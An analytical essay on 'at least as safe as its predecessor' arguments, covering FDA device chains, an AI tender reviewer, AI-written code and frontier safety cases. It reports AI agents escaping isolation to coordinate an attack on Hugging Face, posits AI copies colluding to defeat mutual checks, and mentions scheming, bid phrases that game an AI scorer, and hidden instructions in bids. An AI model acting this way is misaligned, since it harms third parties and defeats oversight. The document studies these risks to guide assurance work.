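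In 2019 Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied what happens when developers update an AI system that people already work with. They found that an update can make the AI more accurate and the team of person and AI less accurate, because people go on trusting it where it used to be right. They measured compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = 920 / 950 ≈ 97%

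In tests on three kinds of high-stakes prediction, ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. Penalising new mistakes more heavily than old ones during training improved compatibility but sometimes reduced accuracy. That loss may be acceptable if users are the main safeguard. If nobody checks the output, familiar mistakes have no advantage, and the haulier should choose the program that does less harm.

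The haulier could keep the old program running in the background, the reverse of the shadow mode described earlier, and send a dispatcher any order on which the two programs disagree. In the example, the dispatcher would have to check 70 orders in 1,000, assuming that the programs never make different mistakes on the same order. If the dispatcher always chose correctly, only the 10 mistakes that both programs make would remain. A firm that replaces people can't do this as cheaply, because it would have to keep paying them.

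### Medical devices and chains of predecessors

Most medical devices with AI reach the American market through a replacement argument. Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law, a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the company must provide evidence that the new device is as safe and effective.

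The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an even older device, and so on back to products sold before the law changed in 1976. In a 2023 study in the *Lancet Digital Health*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced these chains for AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had been cleared by direct comparison with a device without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. For instance, a program that measures a tumour might trace back to one that only displayed the scan, and the older program's safety record would be little evidence of whether the new one measures correctly. The researchers found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is mildly reassuring, but a program could miss tumours without ever prompting a recall.

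The best-known warning comes from a metal hip implant that contained no AI. The manufacturer recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predecessors through 95 devices over more than five decades. The European railway rule that a reference system must still be approvable would exclude some such predecessors.

Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the first device in a chain detects 90 tumours in every 100, and each successor may detect up to 2 fewer than the device before it. After *k* steps, the permitted loss is:

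total permitted loss = k × δ

With δ = 2 and five steps, the last device could detect only 80 tumours in 100. It would miss twice as many as the first, although every company had met the margin.

A strict statistical test makes this worst case very unlikely. A device that is worse by exactly the margin has a one-in-forty chance of passing, so the chance of five such devices passing in a row is about one in 100 million. Devices with smaller losses are more likely to pass. The FDA also clears many devices without a clinical trial, based on laboratory tests and technical comparisons that may be too weak to detect a loss of 2 tumours in 100.

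### What limits the drift

Defenders of the 510(k) route can cite several safeguards, starting with surveillance after a device goes on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, and the FDA can order further studies of some devices. Surveillance works better for a broken hip implant than for a missed tumour, because a hospital may never connect the missed tumour with the software. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use.

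A fixed standard stops drift more directly. If every device in the example had to detect at least 88 tumours in 100, the figure could not fall to 80, however many steps there were. Since 2019 the FDA has let companies meet published performance criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate, but mostly for simple, well-understood products. Such criteria are harder to write for AI because a detection rate depends on which patients are in the test.

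The third safeguard applies to planned changes. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future updates along with the device, so that the company needn't apply again for each one. In its guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, the method for testing them and an assessment of their effects. The law also prevents one kind of drift by letting other companies use only the originally cleared version as a predicate, without the updates made under the plan.

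Because software doesn't wear out, the developer of the sixth device in a chain could also run the first one on the same scans, if a working copy still exists, and report both comparisons. This would take little extra work and would reveal any loss that had built up over five clearances.

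## General-purpose AI in place of office and engineering staff

Developers of medical software can often check its answers against a biopsy or a later diagnosis. Much office work, such as scoring bids for government contracts, has no such check. Employers now give some of this work to general-purpose AI models, like those behind chatbots, which can both review bids and write software. Anyone making a replacement argument for such a model has no known correct answers to check it against, and the model was not designed for the particular job.

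### An argument for jobs with no answer key

In January 2026 Lee and colleagues proposed a way to structure the argument for such jobs, which they call the marginal-risk pattern without ground truth. Ground truth means known correct answers. Marginal risk here means the risk of the new arrangement minus the risk of the old one. An employer who followed the pattern would need five things:

1. A claim that the AI system is at least as safe as a named comparator for a named task, on stated measures.

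2. A comparative argument. The employer shows that both do the same task with the same data in the same setting, then compares them on three kinds of measure: how stable their answers are when someone rewords the question, how well they do the parts of the task that affect safety, and how they cope when people or other AI systems try to trip them up.

3. A threshold, which is the non-inferiority margin δ, and a stated level of confidence that the difference in risk is no larger.

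4. A justification of the comparator, such as its track record or a rule that accepts it as a standard.

5. Evidence, including test protocols, data, expert reports and independent audits of how fair the comparison was.

For the third step, Lee and colleagues suggest combining the measures into a single index. This is the least attractive part of the pattern, because a system that is easy to trick could offset that weakness by being very consistent. Setting a separate threshold for each measure would avoid this problem.

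The pattern responds to Lee and colleagues' finding that comparative claims often leave the threshold and the comparator's assurance status undefined. That finding probably rests on a small part of the 112 studies they reviewed. They classified nine studies as arguing explicitly by comparison and five more as doing so implicitly, whereas 22 argue explicitly from compliance with standards or good practice. They also found that at most a tenth of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring after deployment. Without that link, a comparison can go out of date unnoticed, which is a particular problem when an outside supplier can change the model without telling the employer.

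### Replacing one of two tender reviewers

Lee and colleagues try out the pattern on a pilot system for government tenders. In the existing process, two officials independently score each supplier's bid on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If they disagree, they discuss it or a third person moderates. The pilot replaced one of the two officials with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

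The test relied on measuring the model's agreement with people, so the designers sensibly did not train it on past tenders. Training on those tenders might have led it to agree just by reproducing people's old decisions. The designers gave it the bid, the policy documents and the scoring rules, and asked for an assessment with reasons.

The researchers prepared 200 synthetic tenders. Two humans assessed them as one pair, and a human and the AI system assessed them as another. The inconsistency rate was 3.0% for the two humans and 2.8% for the human and the AI system. Using a threshold of 5%, Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse and that a government could safely adopt it as a partial replacement for human review.

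### What the tender figures support

The difference of 0.2 percentage points is far too small to mean anything in a test of this size. Suppose an inconsistency is a tender on which the two reviewers disagreed. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.030 × 0.970 / 200 + 0.028 × 0.972 / 200) ≈ 0.033

The true difference could therefore range from about 3.5 points in the AI system's favour to 3.1 points against it. At the unfavourable end, the new arrangement would be about twice as inconsistent as two humans. Both pairs assessed the same tenders, so the uncertainty may be somewhat smaller. However, the figures can't be simple counts, because 2.8% of 200 tenders is 5.6. They may be averages over several reviewers or scoring criteria, in which case the calculation is only a rough guide.

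The threshold is also generous. If the largest acceptable increase is 5 percentage points, the AI arrangement could disagree on 8% of tenders, compared with 3% for two humans, and still count as no worse. Lee and colleagues don't explain why they chose 5 points. With a margin of 1.5 points, half the human rate, a test would need about 2,000 tenders under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of passing, assuming the two were equally consistent.

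Lee and colleagues also use the threshold inconsistently. They define it in their argument as a limit on the difference between the arrangements, but when they report the result, they compare it with the 2.8% itself.

| What the 5% limits | Highest inconsistency rate allowed | Do 200 tenders establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The increase over two humans | 8% | Yes, since the increase is probably below 3.1 points |
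| The AI arrangement's own rate | 5% | Not clearly |

The second row is uncertain because 5 inconsistent tenders in 200 would give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 5.2%, and 6 would give about 5.8%. It is also an absolute claim, so it needs no comparison with human staff. A department that copied the case would have to decide whether its claim was absolute or comparative.

None of this would matter much if the test measured the right thing, but agreement between reviewers doesn't show that either is correct. In the following invented example, the AI arrangement is slightly more consistent and much less accurate:

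| Per 1,000 tenders | Two humans | Human and AI system |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Second reviewer wrong | 14 | 24 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 2 | 8 |
| Reviewers disagree | 30 (3.0%) | 28 (2.8%) |

If only one reviewer makes a mistake, the disagreement leads to a discussion that could catch it, but a mistake both make in the same way goes through. The human and the AI system let through four times as many of these shared mistakes as the two humans, which partly explains their better consistency score. They might share mistakes because both give too much credit to confidently written bids. In everyday use, the official might also read the AI system's reasons before scoring, which would increase agreement further without making anyone more accurate.

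Consistent scoring has some value in itself. Suppliers are entitled to equal treatment, and a supplier whose bid would have won with a different pair of reviewers has a fair complaint. But scoring can be consistent and still be biased, for example against small firms.

The researchers could have run a better test because the tenders were synthetic. Nobody can know the true score for "value for money", but they could have planted an expired insurance certificate, a price that doesn't add up or a missing safety plan, then counted how many each pair found. The pattern's third kind of measure, in which someone tries to make the system fail, would also have been useful, because suppliers have an obvious reason to look for ways to raise their scores. A supplier who finds a phrase that raises GPT-4o's scores can put it in every bid, whereas appealing to one official's tastes works only until a different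 official evaluates the bids.

Lee and colleagues define risk as a combination of nine things, including security, privacy and fairness, and say that the trial measured agreement, fairness and the quality of the reviewers' reasons. But they report only the two inconsistency rates, which can't support the full claim that the AI arrangement is as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

They also don't justify the comparator, on the grounds that procurement policy already accepts review by two humans. Official acceptance supports premise 2, that the people concerned accept the existing risk, though suppliers who lose bids may disagree. It isn't evidence for premise 1, because a government can approve a process without measuring how often it picks the wrong supplier. Lee and colleagues criticise other people's work for the same gap.

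Replacing one of two officials with an AI system may also weaken the discussion that follows a disagreement. Two officials have to persuade each other, and either may remember something about the supplier that isn't in the file. An official who disagrees with the AI system can overrule it without discussion, or give in because arguing with software seems pointless. To test this, a department could track disagreements to the final decision under both arrangements, then have experts judge those decisions without knowing whether an AI system was involved.

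### Twice as much code at the same fault rate

Software companies have much better records of their work than procurement offices do. In June 2025 the head of technology at one mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product.

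He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI accounted for only part of this rise, multiplying output by about 1.46. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

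Although there was more code, the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. A revert is one sign that the earlier change was bad, so a manager could reasonably argue that each change was no riskier than before.

Even if that is true, a developer who produces twice as much at the same fault rate also produces twice as many faults. Across the company the increase was larger, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person also fell, from 89% to 68%. The table combines these two trends with three invented figures: 1,000 changes a month at the start, a 2% fault rate throughout, and reviewers who catch half the faults in the changes they review.

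| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 62 |
| Changes that a person reviews | 89% | 68% |
| Faults left after human review | 11 | 41 |

The fault rate is the same in both columns, but human reviewers miss almost four times as many faults. In the harm formula, the number of uses and the share of failures that go uncaught have both risen.

The assumption that reviewers still catch half is probably generous. The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. Reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment, but they had less time to do so.

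The company filled the gap with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. In the example, they would have to catch nearly three quarters of the 41 faults left by human review to bring the number back down to 11. Perhaps they can, but the merge and revert figures don't establish that. An AI reviewer may also overlook the kinds of faults an AI author makes, especially if both use the same model.

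The company therefore made two replacements, giving AI much of the writing and much of the reviewing. People have compared the AI's written output with what came before. For reviewing, the right baseline is the share of faults that human reviewers used to catch. The company could measure that by planting known faults in a sample of changes, as the haulage firm could do with its drivers.

He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. The number of reverts per pull request therefore fell by about a fifth, even though each developer's total rose.

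Reverts also undercount faults, because someone has to notice a problem before the change is undone, and noticing a security flaw may take months. Once AI makes repairs quick to write, developers may repair a bad change instead of undoing it, so reverts could fall even if faults became more common. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and outages. They treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is about the strongest conclusion the results support.

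Some of the extra output may have made the product safer. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. If most of these fixes removed old faults, the total number of faults in the product could have fallen even as developers added new ones. If they mostly repaired faults in recent AI-written code, they were extra work created by the speed-up. The researchers couldn't tell which, though they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

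This was one company, with generous AI budgets and many new projects, but reviewers elsewhere also seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests. Pull requests involving AI were typically less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

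He and colleagues found that, for the same author in the same month, AI-authored changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. Together with the disappearing gap in the 224 organisations, this suggests that reviewers seem to have less attention to give to all changes, not just AI-written ones. A comparison between AI-written and human-written code from the same month would not show this, because both now get less scrutiny than code did two years ago.

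### Failures with no human counterpart

People also score tenders badly and write faulty code, so an employer can at least count these mistakes for both the staff and the AI system. Some AI failures are harder to match with anything in the staff's record.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as running programs. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These counts are approximate because METR relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the enormous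 records, and some of the activity was missing from its data.

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can together do something seriously harmful that is not part of any assigned task, but an employer could not derive a usable rate from these numbers. The 1,200 were the agents that had joined the unauthorised communication, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The tests also involved hacking, which is very different from checking invoices.

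An average employee's error rate is a poor baseline for that kind of failure because it measures how often someone does the assigned task badly. An agent that completed every invoice correctly but also broke into another company's computers would still have an invoice error rate of zero. Counting the break-in as one more error would be just as misleading, because it would weigh the same as a mistyped date.

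Coordination creates a further difficulty. Suppose a firm has 500 clerks, and on average one of them a year deliberately does £100,000 of damage before a colleague or auditor stops it. The firm replaces them all with copies of one AI model. The copies behave perfectly, except that about once in 500 years they all misbehave together. Misconduct per worker is exactly as common as before:

clerks: 500 × 1/500 = 1 case a year

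AI copies: 500 × 1/500 = 1 case a year on average

If the 500 copies each did £100,000 of damage, the expected harm would also be the same, at £100,000 a year. But checks by honest colleagues kept the clerks' damage to £100,000. If the AI copies check one another, no honest checker is left to stop them in the bad year. If the total damage then reached £500 million, the expected harm would be £1 million a year, ten times as much as with the clerks.

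The firm would have about a 90% chance of going fifty years without this happening. Like the haulage firm's map error, this is a common-cause failure, but it is worse because the fault also disables the checks.

### Fraud and sabotage by staff

Supporters of the replacement argument can reply that staff also steal from their employers, leak secrets and wreck systems after being dismissed. In 1995 a single trader, Nick Leeson, bankrupted Barings Bank with losses he had hidden. It would be unfair to compare the worst behaviour of AI systems with the ordinary mistakes of honest employees.

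The reply is right that if an assessment counts deliberate harm by the AI, its human baseline should include deliberate harm by staff and all the damage it causes. An employer who includes this may find that the existing risk is larger than the directors thought. Banks, for instance, already assume that some staff will try to steal, and they design their procedures accordingly.

But those procedures depend on facts about people. One clerk enters a payment and another approves it, so a thief would have to find a willing accomplice and risk being reported. Leeson could hide his losses partly because he also ran the office that settled his trades. If one AI model both enters and approves payments, the procedure still has two steps, but the second may no longer be an independent check. Staff also fear prison and the loss of their careers, and it is far from clear that an AI system has anything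 equivalent to lose. A firm that compares AI misconduct with the human record therefore needs to ask how much of that record depends on safeguards that work only on people.

AI systems also have advantages. An employer can run the same model through thousands of simulated opportunities to misbehave before giving it access to anything, record every action it takes and cut off its access in seconds. No employer could do all this with a job applicant. A model may behave differently when the opportunity is real, but the tests could still give an employer much more information than references and an interview do.

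One sensible approach is to compare only the hazards that the old and new systems share, as the European railway rules do. A bank could use its clerks' record as the baseline for mistyped payments and perhaps for small thefts. Coordinated misconduct by many copies of the AI would need a separate argument, probably based on what the copies can access.

Lee and colleagues allow for this with "control-based claims," such as the claim that the system can't connect to outside networks. If that claim is true, the bank doesn't need to know how often the model would misuse a connection. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated, so the bank would have to test the barrier as thoroughly as it tests the model. Requiring a person to approve large payments would add a second barrier that doesn't share the model's faults, as long as the person has time to check each payment.

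### Another meaning of "marginal risk"

The phrase "marginal risk" can cause confusion because it also appears in discussions of the safety frameworks published by companies that build the most capable AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes these frameworks as organisation-wide policies for managing the risks of the companies' systems. In those discussions, marginal risk usually means the extra harm criminals or terrorists could do with a new model, beyond what they could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models.

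The two calculations look alike but use different baselines:

replacement: risk with the AI system doing the job − risk with the predecessor doing the job

misuse: risk with the new model available − risk with only existing tools available

When an AI system takes over a job, its risk replaces that of the person or system it replaces, which no longer does the work. Releasing a model, however, leaves textbooks and older models available, so any new danger adds to the existing one.

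A low marginal risk of misuse doesn't mean that a model can safely do an employee's job. A model might give terrorists no help that they couldn't find in a library and still approve fraudulent invoices. A model that processes invoices very well could also be seriously dangerous if used by someone who wants to attack a power grid. An employer who reads that a model "poses little marginal risk" should check which comparison the developer made.

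Comparing a model with existing tools is reasonable, because withholding it prevents little harm if the same help is freely available elsewhere. But if each new model is compared with the latest tools, risk can drift upward, as it can in chains of medical devices. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with today's tools, and a new model raises that to 12. The company calls the increase small and releases the model, which becomes one of the existing tools. If four more companies do the same, 20 in 1,000 succeed, double the original number, although no company added more than 2. Comparing every model with the same starting point would reveal the total increase.

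### Comparisons in frontier AI safety cases

Some researchers want developers of the most capable models, often called frontier AI, to write a safety case before releasing each one. The main proposals since 2024 use comparison less than the debate about marginal risk might suggest.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* illustrates the idea with an absolute limit. The risk is unacceptable if the system's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million per year or more. Nobody could show that a system meets this limit by watching it in use, because by the rule of three, 95% confidence would require 30 million years of operation without such an event. The paper's sketch relies instead on the argument that the system isn't capable enough to cause harm on that scale even if someone tries to make it do so (an inability argument). For more capable systems, a developer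 would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the system won't use its dangerous abilities.

A developer has good reason to avoid the replacement argument here, because the example assumes that many people can use the model for almost anything, so it has no single predecessor. A government office can compare an AI reviewer with the official who used to score its tenders, but OpenAI can't compare GPT-4o with every person whose work its customers might give it. Replacement arguments about general-purpose AI therefore have to come mostly from the organisations that use the model, or from a developer that sells it for one particular job.

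In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the frontier proposals from the viewpoint of traditional safety engineering. They object that developers would mostly test a finished model and call it safe because they found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that the tests before release are only one part of the evidence. They want developers to identify hazards from the start, remove those they can, reduce the others as far as is reasonably practicable, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

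This approach doesn't use a predecessor as its standard, and it would be stricter for the tender system than Lee and colleagues' approach. A department would have to consider cheap protections, such as an automatic check for missing certificates, even if the AI reviewer already matched a person. Feakins and colleagues also give an example of why measuring improvement alone isn't enough. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that a training method could cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large reduction, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining rate is acceptable for a model with access to a company's bank account.

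Developers do use comparison in frontier safety cases when they argue from one model to another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a developer who concludes that a new language model is safe and acceptable because it does as well on safety benchmarks as widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They use it to illustrate reasoning from test results, but it has the weakness they found in the literature, because wide use doesn't show that anyone has established the older models' safety for the job in question. If all three models would obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's bid, and the benchmark contains no such bids, the new model will pass the benchmark despite this flaw.
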